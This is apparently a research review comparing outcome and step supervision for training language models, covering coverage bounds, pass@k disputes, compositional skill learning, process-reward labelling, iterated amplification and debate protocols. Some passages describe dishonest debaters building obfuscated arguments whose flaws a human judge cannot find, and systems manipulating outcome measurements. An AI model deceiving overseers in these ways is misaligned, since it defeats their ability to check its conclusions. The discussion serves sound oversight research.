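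The threshold for multiplication was close to one half instead of one third, probably because the two formats already differ at the first token, so greedy decoding picks whichever format is more common. In the hardest setting, seven digits with 10% worked examples, the model never learned the long format during pretraining, so reinforcement learning could not amplify it.

A base Llama 3.2 3B model fine-tuned on GSM8K word problems, with worked solutions kept in only 5% of the examples, was less accurate than one trained on all the solutions. Reinforcement learning closed this gap quickly, even when it started after a single pass through the fine-tuning data. The model's responses were mostly short at first, and later ones resembled the worked solutions.

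Accuracy then rose above that of the model trained on all the solutions, and the responses no longer looked like the fine-tuning data. Tsilivis and colleagues think the model was drawing on its original pretraining at this stage. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, models fine-tuned with the fewest worked solutions gained the most relative to where they started. But those models had probably trained heavily on MATH before release, so the experiment did not control how many worked solutions they had seen.

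### How likely must a good answer be?

In general, the base model must already give good responses often enough for training to find them. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) expresses this condition with a coverage coefficient C, similar to the one in Jia and colleagues' bound. Here, C is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the best model that training could reach and its probability under the base model. Informally, C is the number of responses a learner must sample from the base model before it gets a high reward by chance.

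For 50-bit parity, the ratio is 4 for a pretrained model that writes the correct chain a quarter of the time and about 10¹⁵ for a model that guesses every value.

Foster and colleagues proved that a learner must draw at least on the order of C samples, up to a cap that depends on how far training lets the model move from the base model. The bound holds for any algorithm that explores by sampling from models, including the models it is training. The learner can need far fewer rewards than samples. An earlier method needs only about d²/ε² rewards for a model with d adjustable parameters, whatever the coverage, but nobody knows how to run it in polynomial time. Good coverage therefore mainly reduces computation, as step labels do for parity.

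The theorem concerns a simple class of models in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed features. It is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out learning a hard problem by first learning easier ones that share its steps. Without those easier problems, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes, the model in practice never earns a reward on the problems that most require new reasoning patterns.

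*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proved that pretraining is good at producing coverage. The paper measures coverage by how often a response from the training distribution is at least N times less likely under the model than under that distribution. If this is rare, picking the best of about N samples works well. The standard loss for next-token prediction adds up small errors over a long response, so it can be high even when coverage is good. In a graph task, coverage sometimes got worse while the loss kept improving, so the model with the lowest loss isn't always the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

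Chen and colleagues' guarantee assumes that good responses occur in the training data, and it is exact only for picking the best of several samples. For methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

Supervised training before reinforcement learning can supply the missing coverage. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trained models to predict the result of applying four string operations in a row. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised training on composed examples first brought accuracy to about 40% or 48%, depending on the set of operations. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% and 61%, respectively, with half the token budget.

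### Does outcome training add abilities?

If reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do, it might only make existing abilities more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Models trained with outcome rewards solved more problems than their base models in a single attempt, but fewer when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

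Base models can solve hard problems through correct reasoning, not just lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the chains for the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one correct chain for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They concluded that current outcome training adds no fundamentally new reasoning patterns, whereas training a model to imitate a stronger model's chains can.

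Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how the curves can cross. If a model solves a problem with probability q per attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Suppose training makes one problem easier and another harder:

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
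| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After training | 80% | 0.1% | 40% | 56% |

The average over a benchmark can therefore fall at large k because of problems like B, even if training has made some other problems solvable for the first time. Small differences also need careful interpretation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states flatly that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do, but its evidence is one run of a 14-billion-parameter model. In that run, pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, a difference of one problem in 30.

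### Learning to combine known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed a task that could not have appeared in the base model's pretraining data. They wrote 25 string functions with meaningless names, including one that removes repeated letters, so that "aab" becomes "ab". They first used worked examples to teach Llama 3.1 8B each function separately. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions, rewarding only the correct output, and tested it on functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

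Accuracy on combinations of three functions rose from 5% to about 30%, and on combinations of four from 1% to 15%. On combinations of five, the trained model's lead over the base model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. But on one or two functions, the lead shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. Yuan and colleagues therefore suspect that the usual benchmarks contain too many problems that base models can already solve.

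Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the model's responses to three-function problems ignored the combination. Afterwards none did, and most of the remaining errors came from applying a single function incorrectly. Imitating correct solutions to the same two-function problems worked far less well, reaching at most 2.6% accuracy on three-function problems.

Later experiments give conflicting evidence about where the ability to combine skills comes from. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts helped only if the model had already seen two-part examples in fine-tuning. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. A plausible explanation is that Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, so it earned some rewards from the start. A model that starts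 on problems with three or more parts may earn almost none.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) finds the same condition in a harder task, in which models had to write a program that turns one grid of numbers into another. When the models had been fine-tuned only on single operations, reinforcement learning produced no successful two-operation programs. Fine-tuning on 250 two-operation examples gave a pass@64 of 33.6%, but the examples had to be ones that no single operation could reproduce, since a model can solve the others by a shortcut. Reinforcement learning then added about 2 points to pass@64 and nothing to pass@256 or above, and it did not extend the skill to three operations. The task also differs in kind from that of Yuan and colleagues, who specified in the prompt which functions to combine, while Ma and Anand's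 models had to discover the combination.

Training on single steps can be enough to improve performance on multi-step problems if a model already chains steps together but makes too many mistakes. Wang and colleagues used four invented systems of symbols. In one, each letter stands for a number from 0 to 25, and combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on two to five in a row. Of the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight. Raising the success rate of each step from 30% to 70% would raise the success rate of a five-step chain from 0.24% to 16.8%.

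Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the definition. A model that solves a problem in 0.24% of attempts, or about once in 400, has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row. Wang and colleagues call such a problem unsolvable before training, while Yue and colleagues would say that the model could already produce the solution.

By contrast, Yuan and colleagues found that training on single functions left accuracy near zero on problems that combined three or more. Their base model usually ignored the instruction to combine functions, so getting better at individual functions could not help. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that training on composed tasks improved the separate skills more reliably than training on the separate skills improved performance on composed tasks.

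Joining problems together can make outcome reward act a little like step supervision. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second could be solved only with the answer to the first. The final reward then depends on the intermediate answer, although it doesn't show which part went wrong. Compared with training on the original problems, training on the joined ones raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

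The clearest evidence that training on outcomes can produce new procedures comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The researchers pretrained a transformer on chains of symbol-rewriting steps, so they knew exactly what it had seen, and then rewarded only final answers. The model first became more reliable at single steps, then merged several of them into valid shortcuts that it reused on other problems. When they trained the language model Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits, it found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that, before this training, it had rarely found in 1,024. In the symbol-rewriting task, whether such strategies appeared depended on how pretraining had organized the basic steps.

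### A few decisions in each solution

On ordinary mathematics problems, much of the improvement comes from a small number of choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared the base version of Qwen3-4B with a version trained by outcome reward on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult high-school competition. They let the base model write each solution but inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions:

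| Method | Correct on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model with the trained model's token at about 4% of positions | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model usually opens a long solution with "Alright", so forcing that word resembles making the parity model start a chain. Later token choices contributed more. The combined system's solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248, because each inserted token influenced everything the base model wrote after it.

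These results fit neither extreme in the dispute. The base model could carry out most of a solution once another model had made the key decisions. But making the base model's most likely responses even more likely did not consistently improve its results on AIME, so training had done more than that. Training had also narrowed the range of solutions. With 256 attempts per problem, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone.

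### Outcome-only training in practice

The best-known case of outcome-only training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in 2025. The company applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked chains of reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting reasoning behaviours as spontaneous, but Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that base models already check their work and backtrack before reinforcement learning. "Outcome-only" describes the reward in the last stage of training, and the model may have learned from many worked solutions during pretraining.

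Developers often also add step supervision between pretraining and reinforcement learning. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a small set of worked chains, a step it skipped for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues note that open projects for code and visual reasoning usually start from instruction-tuned models, because reinforcement learning on a base model is less stable and less effective in these areas. Developers can also use mid-training, a further stage of next-token prediction on selected material, which can include worked solutions.

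Outsiders can't tell how much each of these stages contributes to the leading proprietary models, because the developers do not publish the training data or the full training recipe. The missing details include how many worked chains of reasoning the models were trained on, who or what wrote them, and whether the developers rewarded individual steps. Qwen and Llama have public weights, but their pretraining data are also unpublished. Researchers can measure how often these models solve a problem before reinforcement learning, but not how many worked solutions to similar problems the models had already been trained on.

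## What must the supervisor already know?

Whoever writes the worked chains for parity must already have solved the problem. The first row in the tree of pairwise parities uses every hidden bit exactly once, so a supervisor who can fill in that row for any input knows the hidden set and could write a one-line program for the answer. The supervisor must know even more for Wies and colleagues' theorem about polynomial-time functions, which requires a complete circuit for the target. For a pseudorandom function, that circuit contains the secret key.

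People can collect final answers without understanding the problem. Suppose a chemist mixes random selections of 30 substances and records whether each mixture reacts, and the reaction depends on whether the mixture contains an odd or even number of 15 particular substances. The chemist can collect thousands of examples without knowing which substances matter. But to add the intermediate parities to the records, someone must first identify the 15 substances, unless an instrument happens to measure those parities. Without such an instrument, step supervision can only teach a solution that someone has already found.

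### Knowing the steps but not the answer

A supervisor can also know how to solve a problem without knowing the answer to a particular instance. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers by hand takes 2,500 single-digit products, any of which a child can check. Following the edges of a graph is just as easy, yet transformers needed chains of such steps to learn the cycle task. So the learnability gap exists even for tasks whose steps are common knowledge.

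When the steps are this precise, though, a computer can carry them out without any training. Long tasks whose steps take some judgement but no special insight matter more for oversight. Stuhlmüller and Byun described one in a 2022 essay for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant. To find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a system could search for studies and check whether each one tested similar people, was a randomized trial, and had an acceptable risk of bias. It would discard the studies that fail and summarize the rest. A supervisor can check each of these steps without knowing whether the supplements work.

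The essay gives two reasons to supervise the process. Some important tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead or choosing policies, have no outcomes to train on, or none that arrive in time. Where outcomes are measurable, a capable system might learn to manipulate the measurement instead of doing the task. Neither reason concerns learnability, so both would apply even if a system could learn every task from outcomes.

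Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that the history of machine learning favours end-to-end systems, which replaced more structured ones in vision and language processing and performed much better. They also expect strong pressure to tune the parts of any system for its overall results, which would gradually make the parts harder to understand. Supervising steps also doesn't remove the risk of manipulation. In the GSM8K experiment with step rewards, the model gave more correct answers but wrote fewer logically sound chains of reasoning.

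### Writing steps, judging them and choosing easier problems

A supervisor who writes a reasoning chain has to know how to break the task into steps and carry out each one. Judging an existing chain can take less knowledge, because some steps are easier to check than to find. For example, factoring a large number is hard, but multiplying the proposed factors to check them is quick.

A judge has to decide whether a step is useful as well as whether it is true. Suppose the hidden set is positions 2, 3, 5 and 8, and a model working on its parity writes that bits 2 and 4 have parity 1. Anyone can check this, but only someone who knows the hidden set can tell that bit 4 is irrelevant.

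| Form of help | What the supervisor must know | For parity |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the chain | a decomposition and the result of each step | the hidden set |
| Checking that each step is true | the rules for a single step | how to add two bits |
| Checking that each step is useful | what a successful solution needs | the hidden set |
| Supplying easier problems | which problems share the hard one's steps, and their answers | answers for inputs with few ones |

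For parity, supplying easier problems requires only slightly less knowledge from the supervisor than the other options, because the answers for inputs with a single 1 reveal the hidden set.

People who judge steps have often been given the solution. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes annotators who received each question with its standard solution and looked for the first significant error in a model's attempt. An error counted as significant if the reasoning was wrong, or if the step made the correct solution unreachable unless the model revised it. The second condition concerns whether a step is useful, which is much easier to judge with a known solution.

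Lightman and colleagues collected PRM800K, the best-known set of step judgements, for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They gathered 1,085,590 judgements on 101,599 solutions to mathematics problems, or about 11 per solution, and kept about 800,000 after filtering. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), these covered 12,000 problems, or about 67 judgements per problem. Labellers were accepted only if they agreed with the researchers' reference judgements at least 75% of the time.

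For about 95% of the data, the labellers mostly saw wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated as convincing. This directed their effort to the most informative cases, but finding those cases required automatically checking final answers against known ones. The project therefore shows that people can judge steps at scale when the answers are known, but not that they could do so for problems nobody has solved.

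*ToolComp* (2025) reduced the labour by having annotators judge each step as the model wrote it and rewrite only the wrong ones. The model then continued from the corrected step. This produces a complete worked solution, but the annotator still has to find the right step whenever the model fails.

Another method replaces the human judge with final answers. *Athena* (2025) builds on a technique that completes a solution many times from a given step and scores the step by how often the completions reach the known answer. To reduce errors, *Athena* keeps only the labels on which a weak and a strong model agree. These labels need no expert, but they contain only information that can be inferred from final answers. For parity, if the model completes the chain by guessing, both these labels and the step advantages that Jia and colleagues studied are useless.

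A language model can also act as the judge. *PRO-Step* (2026) used one to label the steps of systems that answer questions by searching documents. On 50 solutions checked by hand, people agreed with 84% of its labels. Agreement with a frontier model, measured by κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. The last figure comes from a tenth of the audited steps. Deciding whether a thought adds useful information requires a view of the whole solution, and the researchers attribute the low agreement to the subjectivity of that decision.

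### Learning from decompositions alone

Ideally, a supervisor would only have to split a problem into smaller ones and combine the results. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed such a training method, iterated amplification. The supervisor splits a question into subquestions, the current model answers them, and the supervisor combines the answers. The model then trains to give the combined answer directly, which prepares it to help with harder questions.

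One test task was to apply a given permutation σ to an element up to 63 times. To find σ¹³(x), the supervisor asks the model for σ⁶(x) and gets an element y, asks for σ⁶(y) and gets z, then looks up σ(z). At first the model's answers are random, but the supervisor can square or cube the permutation with lookups alone. Once the model has learned these powers, the supervisor can use them to compute powers 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, and so on.

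The supervisor in these experiments was a program. A second network learned to imitate it, so the program itself had to produce relatively few decompositions:

| Task | Queries to the supervisor |
|---|---|
| Apply a permutation of 64 elements repeatedly | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable after 64 assignments | 6,000 |
| Find which tree in a 64-vertex forest contains a given vertex | 20,000 |
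| Find the distance between two vertices of a 64-vertex graph | 24,000 |
| Add up a function over all 6-bit inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |

Ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned the tasks with at most a modest slowdown, without using the correct answer to any full question, though it took about twice as much computation per question.

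The experiments don't show that amplification makes otherwise unlearnable tasks learnable, since the models trained on answers also succeeded. Both methods relied on a curriculum that started with small instances. With amplification, the supervisor had to provide thousands of decompositions instead of millions of answers.

The decompositions were easy to provide because the program had a good way to split every question, its lookups always returned correct answers, and the training questions included every subquestion it would generate. Amplification would not help with a hidden parity, since splitting the question requires knowing which bits the parity depends on.

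Errors can also build up, because each level relies on several answers from the level below. If the model answers two subquestions per question and adds its own 1% error at each level, accuracy falls from 99% at the first level to about 73% at the fifth, assuming the errors are independent. In the permutation experiment, accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't test whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. They argue that the requirement is modest, because a decomposition doesn't have to be efficient as long as it improves on the model's unaided answer. For example, a person could compare two transit systems by asking about their costs, usefulness and risks, then weighing the answers. Their argument is plausible for questions with many separate considerations, but less so for questions that depend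 on an idea the person doesn't have.

### Letting the model choose the steps

If the supervisor can't provide a decomposition, the model might propose one. Stuhlmüller and Byun anticipated this when they described decomposition as just another subtask. Researchers have since tried it in several ways:

- *PLAN-TUNING* (2025) trains smaller language models to split a mathematics problem into subproblems before solving it, through both imitation and reinforcement learning.
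- *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) asks a language model to divide a long robot task into steps such as moving to an object and grasping it, and builds the reward from them.
- *SCOPE* (2025) uses a language model to propose subgoals for an agent that crafts items in a text-based game.

In *SCOPE*, hand-designed subgoals raised the success rate by only 2% compared with those from the language model. But the model's subgoals were much harder to interpret than the hand-designed ones, which each listed the items the agent should have after a crafting step. Steps can therefore be useful for training even when a person can't see why they help, though an overseer will find such steps hard to judge.

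The knowledge in these methods comes from pretraining and the prompt. The robot system, for instance, receives a description of the task, the environment and the possible states. A language model can split up tasks that resemble ones people have written about, but that is no reason to expect it could find the hidden positions in a parity.

### When nobody can find the wrong step

Even if a model proposes its own steps and a person can judge each one, the model might reach a false conclusion through a long argument in which almost every step is correct.

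This problem came up in research on debate, a form of oversight in which two AI systems defend opposite answers. They examine smaller and smaller parts of an argument until a human can judge the remaining claim. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano found that when people debated physics questions in experiments, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. They call these obfuscated arguments.

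A simplified example uses a large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors below some value and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which, and splitting the range further doesn't help.

In this example, the honest debater could point out that the argument has a suspicious form. The arguments about physics were harder to dismiss on those grounds, because honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps. In one pair of honest argument trees, each tree had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. In places, the judge needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to decide correctly, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

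Finding such flaws with random checks takes a great deal of work. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 50 of them at random finds the error 5% of the time. A supervisor can label all 50 correctly and still usually approve a false conclusion. Amplification has the same weakness, since it also combines many answers that nobody has checked individually.

Experts can often be justifiably confident in an answer without being able to justify it in steps a layperson could follow, because they rely on concepts and intuitions built up through experience. A strong model may know things in the same way. If so, an explanation in simple steps might be enormously long and differ from the reasoning the model used, and even an honest model might not be able to find an error in that explanation.

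### What debate protocols can recover

In the original proposal for debate, the honest side might need exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a human could judge.

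Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by giving the two sides different jobs. A prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim to examine further and earns a reward for correctly saying whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.

The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens at the next level, the error shrinks to one point, so a dishonest prover gains very little. The proof shows that the estimator can make these estimates with computation comparable to the prover's.

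An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, where ρ measures the argument's stability. The main theorem in the paper's first version contained an error, which the July 2026 version corrects with a new definition of stability.

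*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified the protocol. After one debater splits the claim, the other either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to its parts or picks a subclaim at random, with chosen probabilities. If the original claim is false, the chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ. With d levels, on the order of ρᵈ debates, up to a logarithmic factor, are therefore enough to detect the false claim. The guarantee also holds for every question, whereas the earlier one held only on average over questions.

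The number of debates depends heavily on how the conclusion follows from its parts. These are the values for 99 subclaims per level and three levels, with the last two rows calculated from the definition:

| The claim is true if | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|
| most of 99 studies support it, and two thirds do | about 4 | about 64 |
| most of 99 studies support it, and 50 do | 50 | 125,000 |
| all 99 steps are correct | 99 | 970,299 |
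| an odd number of 99 values equal 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

In the last two rows, the protocol is no better than checking all 970,299 parts. The tree of pairwise parities has the same problem. Each step has a ρ of 2, so with 32 hidden bits and five levels, the protocol takes 2⁵ = 32 checks, as many as there are bits.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only to answer individual questions. The decompositions that make parity learnable are therefore among the least suitable for this kind of oversight. A learner benefits when each step depends on only a few values, but an overseer also needs the conclusion to remain correct when a few steps are wrong.

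For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs when a claim depends on every step being correct, and using debate when it rests on many uncertain pieces of evidence. A proof checker verifies every line, so the length of an argument matters much less. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended question.

These results assume that the debaters play well, but they don't show that training can produce such debaters. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied whether debaters can learn to play well when they don't know in advance how the judge decides. They found problems that cooperating debaters can learn with a constant number of mistakes but opposing debaters can't learn at all.

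A judge's errors can also have a much larger effect than errors in ordinary learning. For any constant d above 1, Lechner and colleagues constructed problems that a learner can master with d mistakes if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, every learner makes at least on the order of d × k mistakes. When d is 10, 1,000 wrong verdicts can lead to about 10,000 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. In an ordinary online learning problem of similar difficulty, 1,000 wrong labels would lead to only about 1,100 mistakes.

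### Where steps can help an overseer

Step supervision can teach what outcome supervision can't when the supervisor knows a method the model lacks. This is useful even if the supervisor could already solve the problem, because a trained model can apply the method faster and more often. The supervisor can be another model, and the method can consist of routine judgements that no ordinary program could make.

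A model stronger than its supervisor may have learned a method the supervisor doesn't know. The supervisor then needs the steps to check the model, but the learnability theorems don't guarantee that this check will work. They assume correct labels, which are hardest to get when a problem depends on an unfamiliar concept or a structure nobody has found.

Supervising steps is more promising for tasks like the literature review, where the judgements are familiar and the conclusion can still hold despite some mistakes. How many important tasks are like this is an empirical question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open when stable arguments exist in messy, informal settings, and the amplification experiments used a program in place of the person who would have to find the decompositions.
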